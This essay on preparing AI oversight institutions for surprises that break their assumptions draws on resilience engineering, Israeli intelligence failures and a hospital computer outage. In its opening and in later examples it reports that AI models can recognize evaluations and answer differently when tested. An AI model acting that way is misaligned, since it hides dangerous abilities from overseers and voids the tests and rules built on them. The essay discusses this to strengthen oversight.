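# Preparing AI oversight institutions for surprises that break their underlying framework

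## Oversight of AI and the study of resilience

AI oversight is the work of checking advanced AI systems, and the companies that build them, for signs of serious danger. It can go wrong in two different ways. For example, a regulator might expect a new model to answer 40% of the questions on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the model answers 70%. The regulator then corrects the forecast, introduces some safeguards earlier and keeps using the test. A different problem arises if the regulator learns that the model can distinguish the test from ordinary use and answers differently when tested. Correcting the forecast doesn't help in this case, because every earlier score is in doubt, and so is every rule based on those scores.

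The second case is plausible. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries and international organizations helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Disaster researchers call the unexpectedly high score a situational surprise. They call the broken test a fundamental surprise because it refutes a belief about how things work.

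An oversight institution's rules, tests and reports all depend on a framework of assumptions about what can go wrong, when, and how anyone would notice. Better forecasts and wider margins prepare the institution for surprises within that framework. Surprises that break the framework are harder to prepare for, because nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has thought of. Most of the useful research on this problem comes from outside AI.

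### Who checks, and with what

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) used "control" for measures that prevent a failure before or while a system runs, such as a filter that blocks a dangerous answer. They used "oversight" for work that detects failures, repairs them or changes incentives, such as an auditor's review of last month's logs. The auditor has to understand the system well enough to recognize a failure, and often needs an instrument to do so. Manheim and Homewood gave the example of a speedometer, which gauges a car's speed better than the driver's senses can. AI evaluators depend on their tests in much the same way.

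Much of the oversight of AI happens inside the companies that develop it. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer must approve each one.

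Outside evaluators check some of this work, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's.

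Governments have their own testing bodies. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as it is now called, in the Commerce Department. CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and this has raised concerns about the center's independence.

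Binding rules come mainly from elsewhere. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. California's SB 53 requires companies to be transparent about their safety policies and about incidents, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

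All of these bodies work with a fairly small kit of tools:

- An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a fixed set of questions, or a red-teaming exercise, in which people play the attacker and adapt their attempts to the model in front of them. Bengio and colleagues warned that a red team's failure to find a risk does not make the risk low.
- A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due.
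- A company safety policy is a developer's published document on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models that act autonomously.
- An incident report records a case in which building or using AI led to harm, directly or indirectly, so that others can learn of it.

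These layers of protection are only partly independent, because they draw on one another. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), company safety policies served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. When OpenAI (2026) explained how it meets the Californian and European requirements, it named its own earlier policy as the foundation. So a mistaken assumption in a company's policy may well recur in the rules meant to catch the company's mistakes.

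### If this ability appears, then that safeguard is due

An if-then commitment combines evaluations, thresholds and policies. Bengio and colleagues gave the example that if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, its developer adds tighter security, restrictions on use and real-time monitoring. Regulators who act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. A conditional rule lets them decide on the response now and put it into effect only if a model gains the ability.

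A current, more complex example comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8. One of its thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

For the second route, the company must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, if an ordinary year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double speed produces two ordinary years of progress, for a gain of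 9 × 9, or 81 times.

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic classes it as "highly capable". If a Risk Report on such a model has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and publish a commentary. Anthropic also plans security research, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work and systematic tests of its models' behavior. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but declines to commit to them unilaterally, arguing that the world might be less safe if a careful company stopped while others went on. The first version of the policy was stricter on this point, and GovAI recounted that Anthropic had committed in it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

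On November 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quoted the securities filing in which the company based this finding on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the documentation for its newest model that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true. METR had just agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. So it can be hard to establish whether the "if" condition has been met, even with good access to the evidence.

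The rule works only if somebody has named the dangerous ability in advance, because a danger missing from the table triggers nothing. Somebody must also recognize the ability when it arrives, and Anthropic wrote that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In a note of February 10, Anthropic (2026) had already conceded that ruling out an earlier version of the research threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The doubling test also needs a baseline for how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, which becomes harder to know as AI does more of the work.

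A safeguard that takes six months to build is useful only if someone sees the ability coming at least six months before it does harm. The word "expect" in Anthropic's threshold lets the company act somewhat earlier, but makes the decision depend on a forecast. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for its highest tier of ability, called Critical, and only before release for the tier below. The Critical requirement addresses danger inside the laboratory, but again only from abilities on the list.

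These assumptions are all defensible. Developers have also found ways to act while in doubt. In 2025, several of them added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This approach handles uncertainty about an identified danger rather well, but it does not help with dangers that no one has identified.

### Resilience engineering

Resilience engineering, a branch of safety science, studies how organizations cope when such assumptions fail. It took shape in October 2004, when fourteen researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden. They wanted to detect an organization's drift toward failure before a breakdown, and they had noticed that what counts as "normal" in a hazardous workplace is highly negotiable. Researchers in the field have since studied aviation, anesthesia, space mission control, power plants and other settings.

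The characteristic method of resilience research is incident analysis, a close reconstruction of how people handled an event they had not foreseen. For example, Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, reconstructed a hospital's computer failure from notes, formal reviews and interviews from during and after the event. Resilience engineers assume that the work before an accident is the same kind of work that succeeds on other days, with the same conflicting goals and shortage of time, so the analyst is not mainly looking for the person who made a mistake. Investigators who study such work only after accidents get a biased sample and may mistake an ordinary adjustment for the cause.

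David Woods, one of the field's leading researchers, draws the distinction that matters most for AI, between robustness and resilience. Woods uses "robustness" to mean the ability to handle disturbances that somebody anticipated. Resilience is the ability to keep functioning and adapt when nobody anticipated the disturbance. It includes what he calls graceful extensibility, a system's ability to extend what it can do when a surprise exceeds what it was built for. A filter trained to block known tricks for extracting weapons advice makes a model more robust. So does a team that retrains the filter whenever users find a new trick, since the company expected new tricks and set up the team to handle them. Resilience is needed when the danger has nothing to do with users' requests, and somebody has to move people, authority and computing power to a problem for which no team exists.

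By this standard, most AI oversight builds robustness, and much of it is worth having. But the distinction between robustness and resilience is not perfectly clean. Bengio and colleagues observed that some common measures, including staged release and continuous monitoring, can also reduce certain unexpected risks. For example, a company that has given a model to only a few users can withdraw it for a reason that no one wrote down beforehand.

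Erik Hollnagel, another founder of the field, asked what an organization must be able to do to be resilient. His *Epilogue* to the handbook *Resilience Engineering in Practice* defines resilience as a system's ability to adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance, so that required operations continue under both expected and unexpected conditions. He divided this into four abilities, which he later called potentials. The right-hand column below applies them to AI.

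| Potential | What it involves | A counterpart in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Acting effectively and flexibly in regular and irregular conditions | Restricting access to a model, or halting its use |
| Monitor | Following short-term developments and threats, and revising risk models | Evaluations; logs of AI use inside a company |
| Learn | Understanding correctly what happened in past events, and why | Incident reports; revisions of a company safety policy |
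| Anticipate | Looking for long-term threats and opportunities | Forecasts; capability thresholds |

Hollnagel (2010) held that an organization lacking any one of the four potentials is not resilient, however good it is at the others. He also argued that counting accidents cannot measure resilience, because resilience is something a system does rather than something it has. An AI developer with no catastrophe on its record may be resilient, or it may not yet have met a surprise that would show it is not. Hollnagel instead proposed questioning an organization about each potential in turn. In an example that Hollnagel (2022) presented, the questions about monitoring include whether the organization has an accurate picture of its own processes and whether it looks for new indicators.

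Of the older safety methods, probabilistic risk assessment, long a standard tool in nuclear power, contrasts most sharply with the study of resilience. The analyst lists the faults that could start an accident, traces the sequence of further failures needed for each fault to do harm, assigns a probability to every step and multiplies them. For example, if a fault occurs once in 100 years, and each of two safeguards fails one time in 100, the accident should happen once in a million years, provided that the safeguards fail independently. Adding up the results for all sequences gives the total risk. A hazard that nobody thought of has no sequence, so the total is the same as if the hazard did not exist.

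AI oversight lists risks but mostly does not quantify them. Researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to advanced AI, but Bengio and colleagues noted that company safety policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Resilience engineers still see a role for risk models. Hollnagel and Rigaud (2006), in *Proceedings of the second resilience engineering symposium*, criticized conventional safety work for relying on hindsight, tables of errors and probabilistic risk management, but they still wanted organizations to have risk models and to keep monitoring and revising them.

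There are reasons to be cautious about applying resilience research to AI. Some of the field's own researchers concede that its concepts are underspecified and that few empirical tests of them exist. The field also treats operators who became expert by living through earlier failures as a main source of resilience. AI oversight has few such people so far, and the systems they watch change from month to month. Hollnagel's four potentials (responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating) are also not equally available when a surprise breaks the framework. Wears and Webb argued that nobody can monitor for or anticipate an event that was inconceivable beforehand, so at first an organization can only respond and learn.

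## Situational surprise and fundamental surprise

The idea of an event that is inconceivable beforehand owes much to the Israeli researcher Zvi Lanir, who set it out in a 1983 book on the Yom Kippur War. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Israel had a small regular army and depended on reservists, who needed time to mobilize. According to *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996), Israel's plans assumed more than 48 hours' warning because the director of military intelligence had promised that much. Nobody outside the intelligence services knew enough to check the promise, and the preparations did not include mobilization until the last day.

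Israeli officials had plenty of information. They knew, for instance, that Egypt had Soviet antiaircraft missiles, though not how it would use them. But they believed that Israel's air superiority ruled out an attack for the time being. Intelligence estimates put the earliest danger in 1975, and in July 1973 the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, said he expected no general war for ten years. Meanwhile, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was planning a limited war, with massed missiles to hold off Israel's air force. He could win such a war politically even if he lost it militarily. Israeli planners, who saw no point in a war without military victory, had not allowed for that.

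Lanir would have called this a situational surprise if Israelis had been wrong only about the date, but he thought they had discovered something worse. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) quoted his view that "Israel's self-image, including perceptions of its military and societal strength, was flawed". Chorev, summarizing the same book, described a fundamental surprise as a problem for the whole nation, not just its intelligence services.

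### Webster and his wife

Lanir explained the difference with an apocryphal story about the American lexicographer Noah Webster. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) reprinted a version in which Webster came home unexpectedly and found his wife in the arms of a servant. "You surprised me," she said. He replied that she had astonished him.

Mrs. Webster knew about the affair and knew that her husband might discover it. She was wrong only about when he would come home, and her ideas about herself, her husband and her marriage were as accurate as before. Webster had to revise his ideas about all of them, and he could not tell how much else he had missed. His was the fundamental surprise, which Lanir defined as a "sudden revelation of the incompatibility between one's self-perception and his environmental reality". Lanir gave four marks that set it apart:

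1. A fundamental surprise refutes basic beliefs about how things work. A situational surprise is compatible with them.
2. Nobody can say in advance what to watch for. Mrs. Webster could have posted a lookout at the door. Webster had no reason to watch anything in particular, because he did not know that anything was in doubt.
3. Advance information does not avert the surprise. One fact, that her husband would be home early, would have saved Mrs. Webster. Any fact clear enough to warn Webster would have astonished him in its own right.
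4. Learning from the event is hard. Mrs. Webster needs a better lookout. Webster has to give up his view of his marriage.

The third mark is the least intuitive, and Lanir's readers describe it differently. Wears and Webb make the strongest claim in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, that advance information "actually causes the surprise". Woods and colleagues reported only that no single piece of information could have prevented the surprise, and that an outside observer could have read the earlier signs. Both versions can be true, depending on how clear the information is. If a friend had shown Webster a love letter a week earlier, he would have been astonished then, but if the friend had mentioned only a closed door, he would probably have explained it away.

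Good information can make a fundamental surprise come earlier, though it cannot make it painless. The extra time is still very valuable to an overseer. An AI regulator who discovers in a routine audit that a test is worthless has time to replace it, which they would not have during an emergency.

As for the fourth mark, Webster can easily avoid learning. He can blame the servant for attacking an innocent woman, or decide that his wife had a momentary lapse. Woods and colleagues, following Lanir, called this the fundamental surprise error. An institution makes this error when it explains a fundamental surprise as a local or technical fault, and so keeps its basic beliefs.

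Woods and colleagues' main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The American nuclear industry had thought of its plants as purely technical systems and planned for large equipment failures. The accident instead came from several small failures and operators' misreadings of them. The first investigators proposed changing how people and machines worked together, but the industry then shifted toward local, technological fixes. Woods and colleagues saw the verdict of "human error" as a common form of the same mistake, since a company can retrain or punish an operator without changing anything else.

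The first mark defines a fundamental surprise, and the other three are what one would expect if it holds. Each of those three is weaker evidence on its own. For example, an institution can also find it hard to learn from a situational surprise because the remedy is expensive.

### Was 1973 fundamental?

Shmuel Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, disagrees with Lanir that the 1973 war was a fundamental surprise. In *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (2025), Bar defines a situational surprise as one that comes from a known threat that analysts considered improbable at the time, and a fundamental surprise as a scenario they never considered possible. The more severe fundamental surprises involve an adversary or a region that nobody had told the intelligence services to study. Bar calls the war a situational surprise because Egypt and Syria were the main subjects of Israeli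 intelligence in 1973.

Good evidence supports Bar's reading. Roy Naon, a reserve officer in the Israeli army, noted in a Hebrew article, *The Strategic Surprise of October 7 as an Absurd Fundamental Surprise*, that military intelligence had judged that Egypt would not try to cross the Suez Canal until it could match Israel's air power and had met some other conditions, but had never judged Egypt technically unable to cross. Military intelligence therefore considered a crossing possible but unlikely.

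Bar draws the line there because he is interested in recovery. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American signals intelligence had only a handful of Japanese linguists, and until 1937 it had one. Intercepting more messages after the attack did little good while so few people could read them. In 1973, Israel already had analysts who knew the enemy, and once the war began it could use sources it had been holding back.

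Bar asks whether the threat was on the list, and Lanir asks whether the institution's picture of itself survived. In 1973 the threat was on the list but that picture did not survive, so both men can be right about the facts while using the same word for different things.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. Bar counts the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that threatened Israel's shipping route through the Red Sea, as a fundamental surprise for Israel because its intelligence on Yemen was sketchy. Israeli analysts had a great deal to learn about the Houthis, but it is hard to name a basic belief about Israel that the Houthis refuted, so the surprise was probably situational by Lanir's definition. The table below shows how the answers to the two questions combine. The case of the infiltrators is Naon's example of a situational surprise.

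| | Picture of itself survived | Picture of itself did not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Threat on the list | Infiltrators enter an Israeli village without warning | Israel in 1973 |
| Threat not on the list | Israel and the Houthis | Webster |

An AI regulator can use Bar's question to find out how much expertise it lacks. If criminals use AI in a way that no company safety policy mentions, the regulator may need new specialists, but its tests and reports on other dangers are as good as before. It can use Lanir's question to find out whether it can still trust its existing tests and reports. Discovering that it can't is usually worse than discovering a lack of expertise, because the regulator may keep relying on them.

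### The attack of October 2023

On October 7, 2023, about 3,000 fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through Israel's border barrier in more than 30 places, according to *The Modern Blitz* (Bengo, 2026). They disabled the surveillance system with cheap drones and other simple means, and held parts of the border region for hours. *The New York Times* later reported that Israeli officials had obtained the attack plan more than a year earlier. Hamas followed the plan closely and killed about 1,200 people, according to the Lowy Institute's *Israel may have known about Hamas' plan to attack a year ago*.

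Shapira, a retired colonel in Israeli military intelligence, calls this a fundamental surprise and identifies three beliefs it refuted. Israeli leaders believed earlier operations, the barrier and economic concessions would keep Hamas from starting a war. The army believed its sensors and the barrier would stop any raid. The intelligence services believed they knew Hamas well enough to see a planned offensive coming. In Shapira's account, analysts who received the plan in 2022, under the name "Jericho Wall", dismissed it as "imaginary" because they thought Hamas could not carry it out.

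Shapira also uses Lanir's term "relevance gap" for a growing mismatch between an institution's concepts and the reality they are meant to describe. On this view, the gap had been growing for years before the attack exposed it. Shapira wants intelligence officers and commanders to look for such gaps together, partly through a key assumptions check, a systematic review of the beliefs an analysis depends on.

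Bar calls the same attack "a situational surprise in the guise of a fundamental surprise" and cites Israel's quick recovery as evidence. Israeli intelligence knew Hamas and the Lebanese group Hezbollah in extraordinary detail, and the army soon went on the offensive against both. Bar considers the high point to be the operation in which Israel disabled thousands of Hezbollah operatives through their pagers.

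This is good evidence that Israel knew its enemies but weak evidence that its beliefs about them were right, because an institution can have excellent intelligence on an opponent and still be wrong about what the opponent dares to do. Moreover, the pager operation targeted Hezbollah, so it is weak evidence of how well Israel had understood Hamas. Shapira reported that the head of research in military intelligence had expected an attack from the north, where Hezbollah was.

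The first hours seem to fit Bar's reading much less well. Matania (2025), in *October 7th*, reconstructed the air force's morning from press reports of its internal review. At first the air force treated the invasion as a set of isolated terrorist incidents and sent soldiers and crews to shelters. Its first drone strike came at 07:15 and its first strike by combat aircraft at around 08:00. At 09:30 its commander ordered crews to bomb everything within a kilometer of the fence on both sides, while other aircraft were still attacking less relevant targets deep inside Gaza. Matania argued that recovery from a fundamental surprise depends on how quickly people can change their perception of reality, as well as on the damage they suffered.

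Matania also argues that the surprise would have been situational if the army had been ready for an invasion of this size and had been wrong only about its timing. The army had made no such preparations, so Matania sides with Shapira.

Naon goes further, arguing that senior analysts did not consider a large ground invasion possible at all. He calls the result an "absurd" fundamental surprise. A mathematician who finds a division by zero in a proof throws out the result and looks for the error, and Israeli analysts treated their warnings the same way. They had the plan, repeated alerts from a noncommissioned officer in signals intelligence, and reports of a 12-hour Hamas exercise near the fence in May 2023 that rehearsed most elements of the attack. According to Naon, senior analysts rejected this evidence because of the conclusion it supported, not because they doubted its quality.

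In 1973, by contrast, a warning from a senior source about 12 hours before the attack did change minds. Israel afterward set up a devil's advocate function to challenge official assessments and encouraged junior analysts to dissent. Because of that encouragement, the officer's warning reached the intelligence officer of the Gaza division. It had no effect there because the event it described was not among the scenarios considered possible, so there was no probability estimate to revise.

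Naon's argument also reveals a problem with Bar's test, because whether a threat was "on the list" depends on how specifically one describes it. Israel's list certainly included "an attack by Hamas" but apparently not "an invasion by thousands of Hamas fighters". Bar's own classifications are inconsistent on this point. He calls the atomic bomb a fundamental surprise for Japan because its leaders considered the bomb infeasible, even though Japan was already at war with the United States and knew of the technology. Israeli analysts thought much the same about Jericho Wall. A company safety policy that lists "cyberattacks" has the same problem, since the entry may not cover the kind of attack that matters.

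Shapira has the better case so far, but it is provisional because he and Naon both worked from press reports and other preliminary accounts, before any official inquiry. Flawed beliefs may also explain only part of the failure. In *Between Two Failures*, a Hebrew comparison of the two wars, Bar-Joseph (2025) traced the 1973 failure mainly to assessment but found that in 2023 Israel had also collected too little of some important kinds of information. Better collection is an ordinary remedy for a situational surprise. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argued that leaders' priorities strengthened the prevailing view of the enemy when the two agreed. If so, a framework can survive contrary evidence because it suits the people in charge, and improving the analysis will not be enough.

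### Whose surprise, and how deep?

The same event can be a fundamental surprise for one institution and not for another. Bar treats the attacks of September 11, 2001, as a fundamental surprise for the United States because American intelligence had not been told to look for hijacked airliners used as weapons. He adds in a footnote that Israel had a code name for this scenario, "Host of Heaven", and had practiced shooting such aircraft down. Avner Barnea, in INSS's *Strategic Surprise* (2025), reports that the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 surprised the United States but not Israel, because the Israeli intelligence service Mossad had warned its government a year ahead and Israel had stockpiled oil as a result. Bar lists Israel among the countries that the revolution surprised, so the facts are in dispute, but both accounts need to specify who was surprised.

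It also matters who within an institution held the mistaken belief. The noncommissioned officer who warned about Hamas was almost entirely right, but the people who decided how to defend the border were mistaken, and the army deployed its forces based on their beliefs. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company may doubt a test for months while the company's safety policy, and the laws modeled on it, continue to rely on the test.

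A surprise can therefore be fundamental for an institution even if outsiders predicted it. In June 2010, for example, Bar presented a scenario in which the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, fell from power. A senior American intelligence official called it highly unlikely, because the head of Egyptian intelligence had assured the Americans that the succession was under control. Within months the Arab Spring began and brought Mubarak down. Bar classes the Arab Spring as a fundamental surprise for most intelligence agencies, although at least one official had heard a version of it from him.

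Calling a surprise fundamental describes what the institution believed. It does not excuse an institution that ignored its critics and later pleads that it suffered a fundamental surprise. Webster's neighbors may have known everything, and he was still astonished. A correct warning from outside shows that the event was conceivable, which weakens the defense that nobody could have known. The surprise stops being fundamental only if the institution takes the warning seriously enough to change the belief, or to prepare as though it might be false.

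Fundamental surprises also differ in depth. Naon recounted that the US Navy assumed torpedoes could not sink ships at Pearl Harbor, where the water was 30 to 40 feet deep, because the torpedoes it knew of needed 60 feet. Japan had recently developed one that worked in shallower water. The Navy's belief was important but narrow, and the Navy could correct it without doubting its other knowledge of harbors. Naon nevertheless classes Pearl Harbor as a fundamental surprise, while Bar attributes it to misread signals from a known threat. The three failed beliefs about Hamas that Shapira describes went deeper, because Israel's border defense, its policy toward Gaza and its confidence in its own warnings all depended on them.

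An institution can also take useful precautions when its framework is wrong. In the weeks before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence reported a massive Syrian deployment while insisting that Syria did not intend to fight. The army responded by raising its tank force on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, without first settling what danger the deployment posed. In a reply to Barnea that INSS published with the article, the historian Azar Gat argued that Israel would have lost the Golan without those tanks, the last-minute warning and the mobilization that followed.

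Often nobody can tell whether a surprise is situational or fundamental until well after the event. At first, the institution knows only that something unexpected has happened. Lanir compared a fundamental surprise that comes to light through a situational one to plaster falling off a wall. Wears and Webb quoted him as writing that the missing plaster lets people see the cracks but does not explain how they arose.

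Waiting brings a different problem, because knowing how an event ended changes how likely people think that ending was. Woods and colleagues described experiments from 1975 in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some participants how a historical episode had ended, then asked them to estimate the odds of different outcomes as if they did not know. These participants still rated the outcome they had been told about as more likely than other participants did. Later work found that people also misremember what they themselves had expected. After a disaster, a broken framework can therefore look like a careless failure to notice the obvious. Telling people about this bias did not eliminate it, but asking them to explain how other outcomes could have happened reduced it. Records from before the event are the best protection, because they show what the institution believed at the time.

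### Startle, variation, black swans and severe events

Startle is a reflex that has little to do with beliefs. Emotional Competency's *Surprise*, summarizing the psychologist Paul Ekman, noted that a person can expect a gunshot and still jump at the sound. Surprise in the ordinary psychological sense is closer to Lanir's subject. Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel (2012), in *Surprise*, traced it to a mechanism that detects a mismatch between a person's existing ideas and new information. But they were describing a brief state of mind in an individual, whereas an institution may take months to understand that one of its beliefs has failed, and some of its staff may never feel surprised.

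*Surprise Theory*, a paper on roads, dams and other infrastructure, distinguishes normal variation, situational surprise and fundamental surprise by which beliefs need correcting. In an AI evaluation, a score that moves by a point or two when evaluators repeat the test would be normal variation, and no belief would need to change. Evaluators would need to correct their beliefs after a situational surprise, such as a score far above the forecast, or a fundamental surprise, such as discovering that the model recognizes the test.

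Black swans are harder to separate from fundamental surprises because several writers, including Matania and Bar, treat the terms as equivalent. But Nassim Taleb used "black swan" for an event that seemed impossible or extremely unlikely and then had enormous consequences, whereas Lanir's definition of fundamental surprise does not require a large impact. If a laboratory discovered that its main safety test had never worked, that would be a fundamental surprise even if nobody had been hurt.

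Naon found another difference in Taleb's best-known example, a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days and kills on the next. The turkey suffered a fundamental surprise because it wrongly believed the farmer was fond of it. But it never thought the farmer was incapable of killing it, so its surprise was not an absurd one. More evidence about the farmer's plans might have persuaded the turkey, whereas the analysts who read Jericho Wall had such evidence and rejected it.

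Severity is also a poor guide to whether a surprise is fundamental. Three Mile Island was the worst nuclear accident up to that time, but Woods and colleagues called it fundamental because of what it revealed about the industry's view of itself, not because of the radiation. Israel won the 1973 war, which the historian Abraham Rabinovich, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), called both the country's greatest military victory and the most traumatic event in its history.

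A successful surprise attack also does not by itself show that the victim's basic beliefs were wrong. In *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (INSS, 2024), Gat argued that every 20th-century attempt to open a war with a surprise attack succeeded. He later put the number of cases at about a dozen. If a capable attacker nearly always achieves surprise, a victim can fail to foresee an attack even when its basic beliefs are sound, so one has to examine the beliefs themselves.

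Some writers use "fundamental surprise" more loosely. Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* refers to "so many fundamental surprises" in recent wars, including Russia's discovery in 2022 that it could not defeat Ukraine quickly and Hezbollah's misjudgment of how much risk Israel would accept. The Russian case fits Lanir's definition well, since Russia was wrong about its own strength. Hezbollah's mistake was about its opponent, so whether it fits depends on how much else rested on that misjudgment.

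### How to classify an event

An investigator can apply the distinction by asking the following questions. Answering most of them requires documents from before the event, and the answers may conflict.

1. Which belief did the event contradict, and where had the institution recorded it or acted on it beforehand? Without such a record, hindsight will supply a belief that suits the investigator.
2. Would the correct date, place and size have been enough? This is Matania's test. If a developer's safeguards would have worked had they been ready three months sooner, the surprise was situational. If they would have failed on any date, it was probably fundamental.
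3. How many other rules, tests and reports depend on the same belief? The number gives a rough measure of depth, and it shows what the institution has to recheck first.
4. What happened to the early evidence? Analysts who weighed a warning and judged it improbable may need only better estimates. Analysts who rejected it because it pointed to something "impossible" need a wider set of possibilities.
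5. Whose belief was it? A surprise for the board of an AI company may have been common knowledge among its engineers, and outsiders may have published it.
6. Was the threat on the list, and in how much detail? This is Bar's question, and it is worth answering separately. It indicates how long the institution will need to find people who understand the danger.
7. Does the official explanation leave the belief standing, and has anyone tested the belief since? If an AI company blames one faulty test and never checks whether its other tests share the fault, it may be making the fundamental surprise error. Until somebody checks, the investigator should not record the event as merely situational.

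## A hospital computer failure that was both kinds of surprise

A computer failure at a large teaching hospital is easier to study than a surprise in war, where much of the evidence is secret and the participants still dispute who was to blame. In *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, Robert Wears and L. Kendall Webb, two physicians at the University of Florida, found both kinds of surprise in the hospital failure. They did not name the hospital.

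A study of one outage that relies partly on hindsight can show that it is possible for an organization to handle an emergency well and still miss the main lesson, and it can suggest reasons. Without a second hospital to compare, it can't show how often this happens or which reason mattered most. Wears also came to the case with a view on one of the causes the paper gives. In 2008, Wears and Leveson had complained in *Safeware* that nobody had settled who was responsible for the safety of hospital software.

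### The outage

Shortly before midnight on a Monday, a piece of network hardware failed, and nearly every computer system at the hospital and its regional clinics went down. Staff lost access to medical records, pharmacy, laboratory orders and billing. Wears had already described the event in the RISKS Digest (2010), an online forum about computer failures, and the two accounts together give the following sequence:

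1. The IT staff fixed the network hardware, but they also had to restart the main servers by hand. Nobody had restarted these servers for more than 26 months.
2. The servers failed to start. About two years earlier, the hospital had abandoned a "high availability" project, which was supposed to switch work to backup systems when something broke. Some of the project's modules were still installed, and the IT staff did not know it. The network fault triggered them, and they tried to run backup processes that did not exist.
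3. A second, unrelated hardware fault, in a component called an exception processor, also prevented a restart. The staff found the fault and replaced the part.
4. The servers still failed to start. The abandoned project had also changed the permissions on the start-up files, which control who can run or edit them. The IT staff did not know this either, and at first none of them could correct the files.

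The outage lasted 67 hours. The hospital canceled all elective procedures on Wednesday and Thursday, including 52 major ones, and diverted at least 70 ambulance cases to other hospitals. Ordering laboratory tests and scans, and getting the results, took four to six hours longer than usual. The hospital lost no stored data, and Wears and Webb knew of no injured patients.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Wears estimated the direct cost of nearly $4 million by multiplying the 67 hours by $56,000, the hourly cost in an earlier risk analysis. The estimate excludes revenue lost from canceled procedures and diverted patients. Wears also wrote that services resumed at 4 p.m. on Friday, which would be about 88 hours after the failure. The final database checks may be the reason for the difference from the 67 hours, but neither account explains it.

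The absence of known injuries is also weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because neither account describes a systematic search for injuries and many patients had gone elsewhere. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, for which they interviewed 16 staff members at an English hospital that had lost its pathology system for three weeks. The staff generally believed that no patient had come to harm, but they disagreed about whether a major safety incident could have occurred.

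### Using up reserves and inventing new ways to work

Wears and Webb sorted the hospital's responses into two kinds. Adaptations of exploitation use up reserves and slack an organization already has. Adaptations of exploration reorganize the work in ways nobody has tried.

The hospital's reserves were of limited help. It could postpone elective surgery to free staff and beds, but Tuesday's operations were well under way before anyone understood the extent of the problem. It could also send recovering patients home early, but the outage was delaying test results, and physicians were reluctant to discharge patients without them. So the hospital had trouble emptying beds even though fewer patients were coming in.

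The new ways of working helped more. The hospital had a well-rehearsed command system for the region's frequent hurricanes, and it used that system for the computer failure. The command team made decisions for the whole hospital, such as canceling procedures, and managed communication between departments. Units such as the emergency department, the operating rooms and the pharmacy worked out their own methods within those decisions.

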